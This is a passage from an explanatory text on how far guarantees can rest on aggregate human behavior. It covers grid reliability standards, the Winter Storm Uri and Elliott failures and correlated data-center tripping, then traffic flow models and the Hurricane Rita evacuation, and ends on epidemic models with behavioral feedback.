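A small example, which can be calculated by hand, shows how this works. The system has identical 100-megawatt plants, each out of service 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. A shortage is possible on ten days each year. Demand on those days is 1,000 megawatts in nine weather years out of ten and 1,200 megawatts in the tenth, a severe winter.

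| Plants | Shortage days, normal year | Shortage days, severe year | LOLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.196 | 4.60 | 0.64 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 1.35 | 0.16 |
| 14 | 0.004 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

With 13 plants, four must be out at once to cause a shortage on a normal cold day, and the probability of this is 0.31 percent. In the severe winter, two are enough, and the probability is 13.5 percent. The system therefore needs 14 plants, a reserve margin of 40 percent. Large systems need a much smaller reserve margin because they have hundreds of plants and can import power from their neighbors.

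Most of the risk in this example comes from a single winter. If the planners' records had missed it, they would have calculated an LOLE of 0.03 with 13 plants and stopped there. Extra simulation runs would not have revealed the mistake.

### The Texas standard of 2024

An expected number of shortage days does not measure how long a shortage lasts or how many customers lose power. FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) compares Elliott with Winter Storm Uri, which hit Texas in February 2021. FERC is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, and NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grids. The inquiry reports that operators in Texas disconnected 20,000 megawatts of demand during Uri. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as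 long as four days, and estimates of the deaths range from over 200 to over 800. If planners count events, as Texas now does, a grid that had one shortage like Uri's every ten years would meet a standard based only on frequency.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas adopted a broader standard on August 29, 2024, the American Public Power Association reported. The Texas Administrative Code sets three criteria for loss-of-load events in the region run by ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas. Warnken (2024) explains in *Triple Metrics for Resource Adequacy* that an event occurs when ERCOT has to use rotating outages to keep the system stable. The expected frequency of events must average no more than one every ten years. The maximum expected length of an event must be less than 12 hours, with a 1 percent "exceedance tolerance" for longer ones. The third criterion limits an event's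 magnitude, which is the amount of demand that goes unserved in its worst hour.

In a rotating outage, operators cut power to one group of neighborhoods, restore it after a while and move on to the next group. This works only if the shortfall is small enough. Operators keep power on for circuits that supply hospitals and other critical users, so if they have to disconnect nearly all the others, they can't restore one group by disconnecting another. The magnitude limit follows from this constraint. According to ERCOT's *Trending Topic Reliability Standard* (2024), ERCOT and the local transmission operators calculate how many megawatts they can safely rotate in an emergency and update the figure every year.

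The Texas rule is unusually close to the formal idea of a guarantee relative to a world model. The grid meets the standard if "an ERCOT probability-based model simulation demonstrates" that it meets all three criteria. Because the simulation determines compliance, neither a real blackout nor ten years without one would by itself show whether the grid meets the standard. This is reasonable for events so rare, since collecting enough real data could take a century. But the standard protects Texans only to the extent that the model is right about cold weather.

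### When demand and power plants fail together

Cold weather raises electricity demand because people turn up their heating, and it reduces supply by freezing instruments and pipes at power stations and interrupting the supply of natural gas that many of them burn. The FERC and NERC report on Uri found that plants unprepared for the cold failed in large numbers while gas production collapsed, leaving homes and power stations to compete for the remaining gas. At the worst point, unplanned failures during the storm had removed 65,622 megawatts of capacity in Texas and the south-central states.

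Failures like those during Uri have also occurred outside Texas, which has few connections to other grids. In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott hit the Eastern Interconnection, the much larger grid that serves most of the eastern half of the country and normally has ample plants and connections. FERC and NERC report that 90,500 megawatts of generating capacity failed there simultaneously. Including plants that were already out of service, more than 127,000 megawatts were unavailable, or 18 percent of what planners had expected to have that winter. That was 32,500 megawatts more than in the worst-case scenario NERC had published, which combined extreme plant failures, low wind and trouble with gas supplies.

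A rough calculation shows that the plant failures during Elliott were far from independent. Suppose the region had 3,500 plants of 200 megawatts each, and each was independently out of service 5 percent of the time. On average, 35,000 megawatts would be unavailable, with a standard deviation of about 2,600. The loss during Elliott would be more than 35 standard deviations above that average. Even with a failure rate of 10 percent, it would be 16 standard deviations above the average, so a loss that large would practically never happen. Yet FERC and NERC list Elliott as the fifth event in 11 years in which cold-weather failures put the grid at risk.

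This dependence would be hard to see in a power station's ordinary records. Suppose that in the small system with 14 plants, the failure rate rises from 5 to 20 percent on the ten cold days of the severe winter and stays the same on all other days. Each plant's long-run failure rate rises only from 5 to 5.04 percent, but the LOLE rises from 0.03 to 0.56, more than five times the standard. The system would need 18 plants to meet the standard again. Protecting the existing plants against frost would probably cost less than building four more.

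Some planners now let failure rates vary with temperature, which requires knowing how cold each plant can get and still run. Owners document a minimum operating temperature for each unit, but during Winter Storm Elliott, over 75 percent of the failures from freezing happened above that temperature. A model that relied on the owners' figures would therefore have underestimated these failures.

Imports failed for the same reason. The storm was about 2,000 miles wide, and grids that planned to help each other were short at the same time. On December 23, two Kentucky utilities that operate as one system covered their losses with 400 megawatts from PJM, the operator of the grid that stretches from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM withdrew this power at 4:29 p.m. because its own plants were failing. The Kentucky utilities then turned to a reserve-sharing group that included the Tennessee Valley Authority,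 which soon had no power to spare either. Shortly before 6 p.m. they began to disconnect customers, which they had never had to do in an energy emergency.

People's behavior was also harder to predict than usual. ScottMadden, a consultancy, reports that forecasts were about 10 percent too low for Duke Energy Carolinas and 8,000 megawatts too low for PJM, several times the error of an ordinary day. According to Utility Dive, staff at FERC and NERC found that poor forecasts of peak demand at some grid operators were a common feature of the last five major cold-weather events. Such errors are to be expected from models fitted to past behavior, because few earlier days resembled Elliott, which brought a very rapid fall in temperature (46 degrees Fahrenheit in five hours in the Tennessee Valley) just before Christmas. Still, the failures of power plants were much larger than the errors in predicting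 demand, so the part of the guarantee that concerned human behavior held up better than the part that concerned machines.

Operators prevented a wider collapse during Elliott by disconnecting more than 5,400 megawatts of demand at various times, the largest controlled disconnection in the history of the Eastern Interconnection. Hundreds of thousands of customers lost power for several hours in extreme cold. During Uri, the Texas grid came within four minutes of a potential complete blackout, even though its operators had disconnected far more demand.

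### Data centers that disconnect together

A grid must avoid surpluses of power as well as shortages. If a large part of demand suddenly disappears, frequency and voltage rise, which can damage equipment or make it disconnect. LOLE counts only shortages, so a grid can easily meet the one-day-in-ten-years standard and have no protection against a sudden loss of demand. This gap didn't matter much for most of the industry's history, because millions of households never switch everything off in the same second.

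Many data centers can stop drawing power from the grid at almost the same time. On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, where data centers are highly concentrated. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, automatic equipment repeatedly tried to put the line back into service, and each attempt met the same fault. The original failure and these attempts caused six voltage dips within 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. The utility's protective equipment worked correctly and disconnected no customers, but demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts because data centers' own controls switched them to backup power.

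Many of these controls count disturbances. Typically, three dips within one minute switch the site to backup power until somebody reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. Each setting made sense for the building it protected, but a utility's standard attempts to restore a line also produce three dips in a row, and apparently nobody had checked the settings against that procedure.

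Two years later, on July 22, 2026, the same area had a larger event when a conductor pulled loose from its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, puts the loss at about 3,800 megawatts, the largest PJM has experienced. Data centers with 2,970 megawatts of load disconnected after the fault. The loss of their load raised the voltage, and about a minute later the high voltage caused others to disconnect, which PJM puts at 1,099 megawatts. These figures are preliminary and add up to slightly more than the total. The grid's frequency reached 60.092 hertz, above the Eastern Interconnection's normal limit of 60.05. In the 2024 event it had reached 60.047, just within the limit. PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and there was no blackout.

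The first step was a common shock and the second resembled contagion, although people had made the relevant decisions when they designed the sites, not on the day. Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that companies copied reference designs from campus to campus, and that "correlated design produced correlated tripping". He advocates reform of his own industry, but NERC's findings about the counting controls support him. This kind of correlation is easy to overlook because the sites behave independently in normal operation. Dominion, the local utility, notes that their individual peaks do not coincide, so their diversity factor would also look reassuring.

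Planners also lack models of how these customers behave. According to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand*, a September 2025 NERC survey of the industry found that grid models could not predict how 77 percent of the data-center load it evaluated would respond to a disturbance. The share refers to about 33,000 megawatts of operating load. NERC issued its highest level of alert on May 4, 2026. Its *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) lists seven actions, including collecting the settings of each site's protective equipment, studying which faults could make many sites disconnect, and installing recorders to capture how the sites respond. Utilities had to report back by August 3, but the alert did not require them to carry out the actions.

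On July 16, 2026, FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory reliability standards for large computing loads by the end of the year, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026). Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reports that the draft applies to computing sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. The most important rule is a minimum requirement for ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. Wharton notes that the first phase does not include this requirement, and he expects it to become part of a standard in 2027.

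Texas already has ride-through rules, which Savalia says took effect on August 1, 2026. PJM also decided not to wait for NERC, and on November 16 it asked FERC to approve its own requirements, which would start in January 2027 and give existing sites a year to comply. PJM (2026) claims that these requirements would have mitigated the July event if data centers had followed them. PJM already serves about 10,000 megawatts of data center load and expects up to 30,000 more by 2030. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, objects to rules that single out one industry and wants them to reflect what the equipment can do. Savalia concedes that some existing sites cannot ride through a disturbance at all, so a requirement will not immediately make the behavior predictable.

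### Which assumptions carry the guarantee

Averaging is the most secure part of the guarantee, but it covers only random variation in demand between individual homes, which is a small part of the risk. It also depends on the equipment having no unnoticed trigger that makes many loads respond at once, such as the disturbance counters in Virginia.

The simulated frequency of shortages has much weaker support. It rests mainly on weather records and on the assumption that people and power stations will respond to the next severe winter as they did to earlier ones. A few decades of weather contain only a handful of storms like Uri, and directly verifying a one-in-ten-years standard would take far more years of records than any planner has. Customers also change. Planners can apply the weather of a 1980s winter to today's population, but no record shows how much electricity homes with electric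 heat pumps would have used in it.

Spare capacity covers moderate errors in all of this, as long as the spare plants do not freeze too. For larger errors, operators disconnect some customers in a controlled way, which works without predicting anyone's behavior or knowing why demand rose. This protects the grid from collapse but leaves those customers without power, so it guarantees less than most people want. Disconnection also cannot raise demand that is too low. If a fault leads a data center's controls to move it to its own generators, operators cannot make it take grid power again, so they need a rule that applies before the fault happens.

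## Road traffic and the conservation of vehicles

Electricity demand is regular because it averages over many customers. Road traffic has another source of regularity, the conservation of vehicles, which would remain even if all drivers copied one another. If 100 cars enter a stretch of road without exits and 90 leave it, the stretch holds 10 more than before, whatever the drivers intended. Traffic engineers can calculate how fast a queue will grow by combining this exact fact with an empirical one about how drivers adjust their speed to the gap ahead.

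### The Lighthill-Whitham-Richards model

James Lighthill and Gerald Whitham published the standard theory of traffic flow in 1955, and Paul Richards arrived at it independently a year later. It treats traffic as a fluid. The density k is the number of vehicles per kilometer of road, and the flow q is the number that pass a fixed point per hour. The average speed is q/k.

Over a short time Δt, the number of vehicles on a short stretch of length Δx changes by the number that enter minus the number that leave:

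Δk · Δx = (q_in − q_out) · Δt.

As the stretch and the time shrink, this becomes the conservation equation:

∂k/∂t + ∂q/∂x = 0.

The conservation equation is exact wherever there are no ramps, and a ramp only adds a term that can be measured by counting vehicles with a detector. But the equation has two unknowns, flow q and density k, so it can't predict traffic alone. The model therefore assumes that flow depends only on density, q = Q(k). Engineers call this curve the fundamental diagram. Flow is zero on an empty road, rises with density to a maximum (the road's capacity), and falls back to zero at the density where vehicles can't move.

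*Traffic jams without bottlenecks* (Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues, 2008) plots traffic flow against density for a month of measurements from a Japanese freeway. Flow rises with density along a narrow band until about 25 vehicles per kilometer, where the pattern changes sharply. Above that density, flow tends to fall and the points scatter widely. The curve summarizes what drivers do when the gap in front of them shrinks. No law of physics fixes it, and it can change with rain, speed limits or the mix of vehicles.

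### The speed of a queue's tail

Suppose traffic with flow q₁ and density k₁ runs into slower traffic with flow q₂ and density k₂. The boundary between them, the tail of the queue, moves at some velocity w, counted as positive in the direction of travel. An observer who moves with the tail sees cars arrive at the rate q₁ − k₁w and leave at the rate q₂ − k₂w. The tail has no length and can't store cars, so these rates are equal, and

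w = (q₂ − q₁)/(k₂ − k₁).

Suppose a crash has blocked a road, and 1,500 vehicles an hour are approaching at a density of 15 per kilometer, so they travel at 100 km/h. In the queue, the density is 140 vehicles per kilometer and the flow is zero. Then w = (0 − 1,500)/(140 − 15) = −12, so the tail of the queue moves upstream at 12 km/h. After an hour the queue is 12 kilometers long and contains 1,680 vehicles. Of these, 1,500 drove into the 12-kilometer stretch during the hour, and 180 were already on it when the crash happened.

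This calculation hardly depends on driver psychology. The flow behind a full blockage is zero by definition, and the density of stopped cars depends mainly on their length. If they stood at 120 or 160 per kilometer instead of 140, the tail would move at 14.3 or 10.3 km/h. If a highway agency needs ten minutes to detect a blockage and light a warning sign, the queue could grow by up to 2.4 kilometers in that time, so the sign has to stand farther upstream than that. Driver behavior matters more when the queue creeps forward, because its density then has to come from the fundamental diagram.

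### From equations to cells

The American engineer Carlos Daganzo put the theory into a form that computers handle easily, called the cell transmission model. It divides the road into cells, each as long as the distance a car covers in one time step on an open road. The number of cars that move from one cell to the next is the smallest of three quantities: the cars present in the first cell, the most cars the road can carry past a point in one step, and the number the next cell can accept. If a cell holds ten cars, the road can carry five per step, and the next cell can accept two, two cars move and eight stay. When the next cell can accept none, the first cell fills up and the queue grows backward.

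Every car that leaves one cell enters another, so the simulation conserves vehicles exactly. The same rule works for pedestrians in a corridor, with different numbers.

### Traffic signals with a proof

This model is simple enough for formal verification. *Traffic Network Control from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Coogan, Aydin Gol and colleagues, 2014) presents a method for constructing a signal controller for a given road network. The controller provably meets a specification written in linear temporal logic, a language for stating what must hold always, eventually or infinitely often.

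The example is a main road with four signalized intersections and six cross-street links. Each time step lasts 15 seconds. The specification requires that every signal serve its cross street infinitely often, and that each of the four main-road links eventually hold at most 30 cars and never exceed that number again. At the last intersection, each green phase must last at least two steps, which could give pedestrians time to cross.

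The software has to consider infinitely many combinations of queue lengths, so Coogan and colleagues group them into 408 boxes, each covering a range of queue lengths for every link. In a traffic network, adding cars to one link can push the next count on another link in only one direction. The extreme outcomes for a whole box therefore lie at its corners, and the software can bound them by checking a few points. Combining the boxes with 16 signal settings gives 6,528 states, and a laptop computed the controller in about 47 minutes. In a simulation, three of the main road's links filled up repeatedly under a simple plan that alternated between the main road and cross streets, but the verified controller kept them clear.

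The proof depends on several assumptions about people. The number of cars that enter each link from outside must stay within known bounds at every step. The share of drivers who turn each way at each intersection must be constant, and in the example half of those leaving each of the main road's first three links stay on the main road. When a light is green, a known maximum number of cars can leave per step, and each link that feeds the road ahead gets a fixed share of the space on it. The model also excludes drivers who run red lights and stalled cars that block lanes. In the guaranteed safe AI framework's terms, the world model is nondeterministic about how many people arrive but deterministic about what they do after that.

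The result is weaker than it sounds for two reasons. First, when an entry link is full, the model turns further cars away and stops counting them, so it conserves vehicles inside the network but not at its edge. In a real city, those cars would wait outside the modeled area, perhaps across another intersection. Coogan and colleagues mention an alternative, treating any overflow as a forbidden state. Second, the word "eventually" sets no deadline, so a controller that cleared the main road after a year would meet the specification, although the logic can also express deadlines.

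Researchers have also applied temporal logic to freeways, including ramp meters, the signals that limit how many cars can enter per minute. A ramp meter can keep a freeway below its critical density, but the cars it holds back wait on the ramp, so the designer has to decide whether the specification covers those cars.

### Jams without a bottleneck

A small disturbance can grow into a jam even when cars start evenly spaced at equal speeds on a uniform road, so flow does not depend only on density. Sugiyama and colleagues showed this with 22 cars on a flat ring 230 meters around. They told the drivers to follow the car ahead safely and try to hold about 30 km/h. The cars kept their spacing at first, but small differences in the gaps grew, and within about three minutes a cluster of five cars was standing still while the others drove at about 40 km/h. The cluster moved backward around the ring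 at roughly 20 km/h, the same speed as jams on real highways.

In the experiment by Sugiyama and colleagues, a jam formed although nothing blocked the road. Each driver reacted to the car ahead with a delay, and above a certain density such delayed reactions amplify a disturbance as it passes from car to car. The number of cars did not change, so the result was consistent with conservation, but it refuted the idea that density alone determines flow. Some traffic engineers reply that every jam on a real road has a bottleneck behind it, even if nobody has looked far enough to find it. Sugiyama and colleagues accept that jams usually form near bottlenecks, but attribute this to the higher density there.

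In a larger experiment, *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) measured the density at which free flow turns into a jam. They put between 10 and 40 cars on a 314-meter ring inside a baseball stadium. Traffic flowed freely with 25 cars and jammed with 28 or more, so the critical density lay between about 80 and 90 cars per kilometer. That is more than three times the figure from the Japanese freeway, but the cars on the ring drove at a third of the speed and needed shorter gaps. In sessions with 28 to 30 cars, free and jammed flow both appeared at the same density.

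The regularity also depended on the drivers' mood. On the first day, the variation in speed did not grow with density as it does on real roads. Tadaki and colleagues thought that the drivers had been extremely cautious, and they left that day's data out of the analysis, except for the warm-up sessions. This was reasonable for a study of normal driving, but a guarantee based on the curve would have to include the first day, because caution shared by many drivers is a correlated shift.

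### Capacity drop and random breakdown

On freeways, the most serious departure from a single curve is the capacity drop. Once a queue forms at a bottleneck, the number of cars getting through per hour falls, often by 5 to 15 percent. Suppose a merge can pass 2,000 cars an hour while traffic flows freely but only 1,800 once a queue exists. If 1,900 cars arrive each hour, the merge can handle them as long as no queue forms. But if one driver brakes hard and a queue forms, it grows by 100 cars an hour and will not shrink until arrivals fall below 1,800. Because the same inflow can occur with no queue or with a growing one, a verifier has to use the lower capacity to get a safe bound.

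The flow at which traffic breaks down varies from day to day. The same merge may carry 1,950 cars an hour on Monday and fail at 1,850 on Tuesday, because breakdown depends on chance events such as a truck changing lanes. Engineers therefore describe capacity as a probability distribution. If traffic at a given flow has a 1 percent chance of breaking down in any five-minute interval, independently of the others, the chance of getting through a two-hour rush without a breakdown is 0.99^24, or about 79 percent. At a lower flow with a 0.1 percent chance, it is about 98 percent. An operator with ramp meters could choose the lower flow and state the resulting bound on the risk of breakdown, as grid planners do for shortages. Estimating the probabilities would require records of many breakdowns at that site.

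### A fundamental diagram for a whole city

Traffic on a single street is much more erratic than on a freeway, because signals keep interrupting it. Geroliminis and Daganzo (2008), in *Existence of urban-scale macroscopic fundamental diagrams*, found that this disorder nearly disappears at the scale of a district. They used data from December 2001 for about ten square kilometers of central Yokohama, where about 500 detectors counted cars every five minutes. Plots of flow against density were widely scattered for a single detector, but when they averaged all the detectors, the points fell close to a single curve. Flow was highest at an average speed of 13 km/h.

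The curve was the same on a weekday and a weekend day, and in the morning and evening, although people were making different trips. Data from 140 taxis, which covered streets without detectors, agreed with it. The rate at which cars left the district was also nearly proportional to the average flow inside. A city could therefore monitor the total number of cars in the district and hold traffic at the edge when that number approached the critical value, without knowing drivers' destinations.

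Two days in one city are a narrow basis for a law, and a later paper, *Properties of a well-defined Macroscopic Fundamental Diagram for urban traffic*, warns that such curves "should not be universally expected". Whether one exists depends largely on how congestion is distributed across the network. For example, a city might have two equal districts where streets carry at most 600 cars an hour, at a density of 30 cars per kilometer. Flow falls in a straight line on either side of that peak, reaching zero at densities of 0 and 150. With both districts at 30, the average flow is 600. If one is at 10 and the other at 50, the average density is still 30, but the flows are 200 and 500, so the average flow is only 350.

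Traffic is often uneven late in a rush hour, when some areas have emptied and others are still full. A network can then carry less traffic than it did at the same average density while congestion was building. Engineers call this hysteresis. Geroliminis and Daganzo saw none in Yokohama, but other networks show it. A guarantee based on average density would also need a limit on how unevenly the cars are distributed.

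### The evacuation before Hurricane Rita

All of these results take the number of cars as given. In September 2005, Hurricane Rita approached the Texas coast three weeks after Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans. Planners had expected about 445,000 vehicles on the evacuation routes, but about 1.7 million came. According to the Federal Highway Administration, authorities had ordered 1.8 million people to leave. According to HeraldNet's *Houston evacuation criticized*, a Homeland Security official put the number who left at 2.7 million, and other estimates reach 3.7 million. In a survey of 651 people in eight counties around Houston, 76 percent of those in evacuation zones had left, as had 47 percent of those outside them.

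Because vehicles are conserved, the time needed to evacuate is at least the number of vehicles divided by the capacity of the roads out. If those roads could together carry 20,000 vehicles an hour, 445,000 vehicles would need 22 hours and 1.7 million would need 85 hours, which is longer than the time between the first orders and the storm's arrival. Journeys took 12 to 36 hours in temperatures up to 38 °C, and many cars ran out of fuel. By one count, 107 evacuees died, more than the storm killed directly. They included 23 nursing home residents whose bus caught fire.

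The plan was for people to leave in stages, starting with Galveston, on the coast, and followed by areas farther north. But *Hurricane lessons*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that people who were under no order to leave also left, and left early. Lindell, a researcher, told the newspaper that Katrina had frightened them, and that the many Katrina evacuees already in Houston made the danger vivid. This was a common shock, and nobody could have learned its size from earlier Texas hurricanes. Some people also responded strategically. One resident left with his family at 3:30 in the morning to avoid the traffic, which was sensible but would not work if enough other people did the same.

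Local governments had made a similar mistake about each other. Public Health Watch (2026) reports that they planned for their own residents and gave little thought to how other communities would react. Each plan may have been adequate if people in neighboring communities stayed home.

The evacuation did achieve its main purpose, since most of the traffic had left the threatened coast a day before landfall, and Lindell called it successful. But officials could not have guaranteed a travel time, and afterwards they put more effort into measuring the flow than into predicting it. Texas identified 82 sites for real-time traffic counters on evacuation routes, though Risk and Resilience Hub's *Evacuation Planning In Texas Before and After Hurricane Rita* reports that the state initially lacked the $23 million to buy them. Henk, Songchitruksa and colleagues (2011), in *Prototype Design for a Predictive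 Model to Improve Evacuation Operations*, built a tool that combines live traffic data with the storm's characteristics and evacuees' behavior to help officials decide when to open the shoulder or the coastbound lanes to outbound cars. When Hurricane Harvey approached in 2017, Houston's leaders ordered no mandatory evacuation. The mayor said the city could not put 6.5 million people on the road, and the Miami Herald linked the decision to the memory of Rita.

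### Drivers who follow the same app

Navigation apps can redirect traffic without changing the total. Suppose a crash slows a freeway that carries 3,000 cars an hour, and an app finds a side road that is ten minutes faster and can carry 600 cars an hour. If 10 percent of drivers follow the advice, 300 cars an hour take the side road and everyone saves time. If 40 percent follow it, 1,200 cars an hour arrive, and the queue on the side road grows by 600 cars an hour. Once the app detects the delay, it may send the next drivers back to the freeway. If its information is a few minutes old, traffic can swing back and forth between the two roads.

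In the verified signal network, this would break the assumption of constant turning shares while the number of arriving cars stayed within its bounds, so a monitor that measured only total demand would miss it. The assumption was fairly safe when drivers chose routes from habit and local knowledge, since few would learn of a crash and know the same way around it. Leonia, New Jersey, near a busy bridge into Manhattan, had so many diverted commuters that in January 2018 it closed about 60 streets to outsiders at rush hour. Such a ban works like the cap on withdrawals in the bank example.

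### Automated cars and the I-24 test

If the fundamental diagram describes how people follow each other, cars that follow differently should change it. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes a version of the ring experiment in which 21 or 22 cars drove around a 260-meter track and one of them could control its own speed. With people driving every car, a stop-and-go wave formed after about a minute and a half. The researchers then switched on the automatic control, and that car damped the wave by not rushing to close the gap in front of it. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that in a ring test of this kind, total fuel use fell by 43 percent and heavy braking by 98 percent.

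In 2022, the CIRCLES project tested the idea on an ordinary freeway, Interstate 24 in Nashville. It sent 100 cars out among the morning commuters, with cruise control modified to use estimates of the traffic farther ahead. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes the test site, 4.2 miles of road where 276 cameras track nearly every vehicle and regularly record stop-and-go waves in the morning peak.

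The evidence for an effect on traffic as a whole is much weaker for the freeway than for the ring. CIRCLES aimed to reduce energy use by at least 10 percent, but nobody could measure the fuel consumption of thousands of passing commuters. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) explains that the evaluation relies heavily on models that estimate energy use from each vehicle's movement. The test cars were also a smaller share of traffic. If the freeway carried 6,000 vehicles an hour in one direction and each test car passed once an hour, they made up 1.7 percent, compared with about 4.5 percent on the ring. Other drivers could move into the gaps the test cars left, which was impossible on the single-lane ring. Traffic also varies from morning to morning, so an improvement of a few percent is hard to separate from chance.

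Even so, the ring tests show that a few controlled cars can change the relation between density and flow, which undermines a guarantee that treats the relation as fixed. The change could also be for the worse, since cruise control that reacts late and brakes harder than the car ahead would amplify waves. A software update could alter the following distance of many cars overnight. Engineers would have to measure the relation again after each such change.

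### Queues, trips and crashes

The property that a verifier could most securely prove is a limit on queue length for a given inflow. Suppose at most q cars an hour approach a blockage, at a density of at most k₁, and the stopped cars stand at a density of at least k₂. After t hours, a queue of length x contains at least k₂x cars. These can only be cars that were on that stretch at the start, at most k₁x, or cars that entered it since, at most qt. Therefore

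x ≤ qt/(k₂ − k₁).

With q = 1,800, k₁ = 18 and k₂ = 120, the queue is at most 8.8 kilometers long after half an hour. This is a worst-case bound, so it holds even if all drivers act together. Its conditions are easy to monitor. A detector 10 kilometers upstream of the tail registers an excessive flow about five minutes before the cars reach the queue. The condition on k₂ is probably the weakest, since a long line of trucks would have a much lower density than 120 vehicles per kilometer.

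No conservation law limits how many people decide to travel. An operator can cap the inflow with ramp meters or signals at the edge of a city, and a proof can then rely on the cap, but the cars held back still have to wait somewhere. Before Hurricane Rita, holding cars at the coast would have kept the freeways moving and met the specification for the queue, but it would have left the people the specification was supposed to protect in the path of the storm.

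The fluid model also cannot prove that nobody will crash, because it does not model collisions and represents a crash only as a sudden loss of capacity. National crash totals are a regularity of the kind Quetelet described, but they can shift too. Americans drove about a tenth less in 2020 than in 2019, yet road deaths rose by about 7 percent. A proof of crash-free driving would have to cover each car's braking distance and every maneuver by the drivers around it.

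## Epidemics and people who react to them

People who stay home during an epidemic affect its course, whereas the people who fled Hurricane Rita had no effect on the storm. Each contact people avoid is one fewer chance for the disease to spread. As infections fall, they have less reason to stay home, so they go out again and infections may rise. This is an example of behavioral feedback, in which people respond to the state of a system, or to a forecast about it, and their response changes the system.

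In an epidemic, infections and behavior determine each other, so a modeler cannot take infections as given the way a grid planner takes the temperature. A common shock such as a cold spell lacks this feedback, because turning up the heating does not change the weather. Some people also stay home because their neighbors do, which is contagion of behavior rather than disease.

### The SIR model and the final size of an epidemic

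William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the standard model of epidemics in 1927. It divides the population into three shares: susceptible (S), infectious (I) and recovered (R). People mix at random, and those who recover are immune. The shares change according to

dS/dt = −βSI, dI/dt = βSI − γI, dR/dt = γI.

The transmission rate β is the number of contacts a person has per day, multiplied by the chance that a contact transmits the disease. The recovery rate γ is 0.1 per day if people stay infectious for ten days on average. At the start, when nearly everyone is susceptible, an infectious person infects β others per day for 1/γ days. The product, R0 = β/γ, is the basic reproduction number. An epidemic can grow only if R0 is above 1, and infections peak when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R0.

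Dividing the first equation by the third gives dS/dR = −R0·S, so S = exp(−R0·R) if almost everyone was susceptible at the start. At the end nobody is infectious. If z is the share of people who ever caught the disease, then R = z and S = 1 − z, and therefore

z = 1 − exp(−R0 z).

For R0 = 2.5, the equation predicts that 89 percent of the population will eventually be infected. This is an aggregate regularity because the equation predicts the total but not who will fall ill. Chance matters mainly at the beginning. In the simplest random version of the model, an outbreak that starts from one case dies out by chance with probability 1/R0, or 40 percent. If it takes off in a large population, the final share infected will be close to 89 percent.

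R0 depends on how many contacts people have. If they have 30 percent fewer, R0 falls from 2.5 to 1.75 and the final size of the epidemic falls to 71 percent of the population. With half as many contacts, the final size is 37 percent. With 60 percent fewer, R0 is 1 and there is no large outbreak. The reduction also has to last, because if people return to normal after a month, nearly all of them are still susceptible and the epidemic resumes. The final size therefore depends mostly on people's contact behavior, which the basic model holds fixed.

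### Fear and legal orders in 2020

Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, tested whether people reduced their contacts only when governments told them to, in which case a modeler could infer behavior from the law. They used phone location data on visits to 2.25 million American businesses. Visits fell by 60 percent between the start of March and the middle of April 2020. A simple regression on stay-at-home orders suggests that the orders cut visits by about half. But fear of the virus could have caused both the orders and the drop in visits, so Goolsbee and Syverson compared businesses within the same commuting zone and week, such as those in Moline and Rock Island, Illinois, which were under an order, and those in neighboring Davenport, Iowa, which was not.

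Visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points, but stay-at-home orders explained only about 7 of those points. Visits fell sharply on both sides of borders where the orders differed, and much of the fall came before most orders took effect. Visits fell further where more people had died, and customers moved from busy stores to quieter ones. When governments repealed their orders, visits rose by only about 5 percent.

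The comparison leaves out any effect an order had on both sides of a border, so if the Illinois order also frightened people in Iowa, its full effect was larger than 7 points. Visits are also an imperfect measure of contacts, since a masked customer in an empty shop runs little risk. Still, the timing and the link with local deaths are good evidence that most of the change was voluntary, so a model that predicted behavior from legal orders alone would have missed most of it.

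### Mobility patterns that survived the pandemic

Some statistical patterns in how people move were more durable. *Statistical Laws of Human Mobility under Large-Scale Behavioral Shock* (Amaduzzi, Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues, 2026) analyzed phone locations from more than a million people in California and 180,000 in Massachusetts between January and September 2020. The distribution of trip lengths below 10 to 20 kilometers hardly changed during the restrictions, and rare long trips persisted. The typical shape of a person's movements also stayed the same after adjusting for differences in scale and direction.

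Other patterns changed during the restrictions. In California, the two places a person visited most accounted for 62 percent of visits, compared with 53 percent before and after. The number of different places people visited had been growing with observation time t as t^0.67, but now grew only as t^0.53. Someone observed for ten times as long would visit 4.7 times as many places at the first rate, but only 3.4 times as many at the second. People also moved over a smaller area.

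The California data covered about half as many people during the restrictions as before, and the average number of recorded stops per person fell from 163 to 26. Some of the apparent change in movement may therefore reflect who was in the sample and how often their phones reported a location. Even the patterns that did not change would not support a guarantee about infections, because trip lengths can keep the same distribution while people make half as many trips, and the epidemic depends on how many contacts they have.

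### Plateaus that depend on a reaction

Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, added a reaction to deaths to the standard model. They divided the transmission rate by 1 + (δ/δc)^k, where δ is the current number of deaths per day, δc is the number at which transmission falls by half, and k describes how sharply people react. While most people are still susceptible, infections hold steady when this divisor equals R0, which happens at

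δ ≈ δc(R0 − 1)^(1/k).

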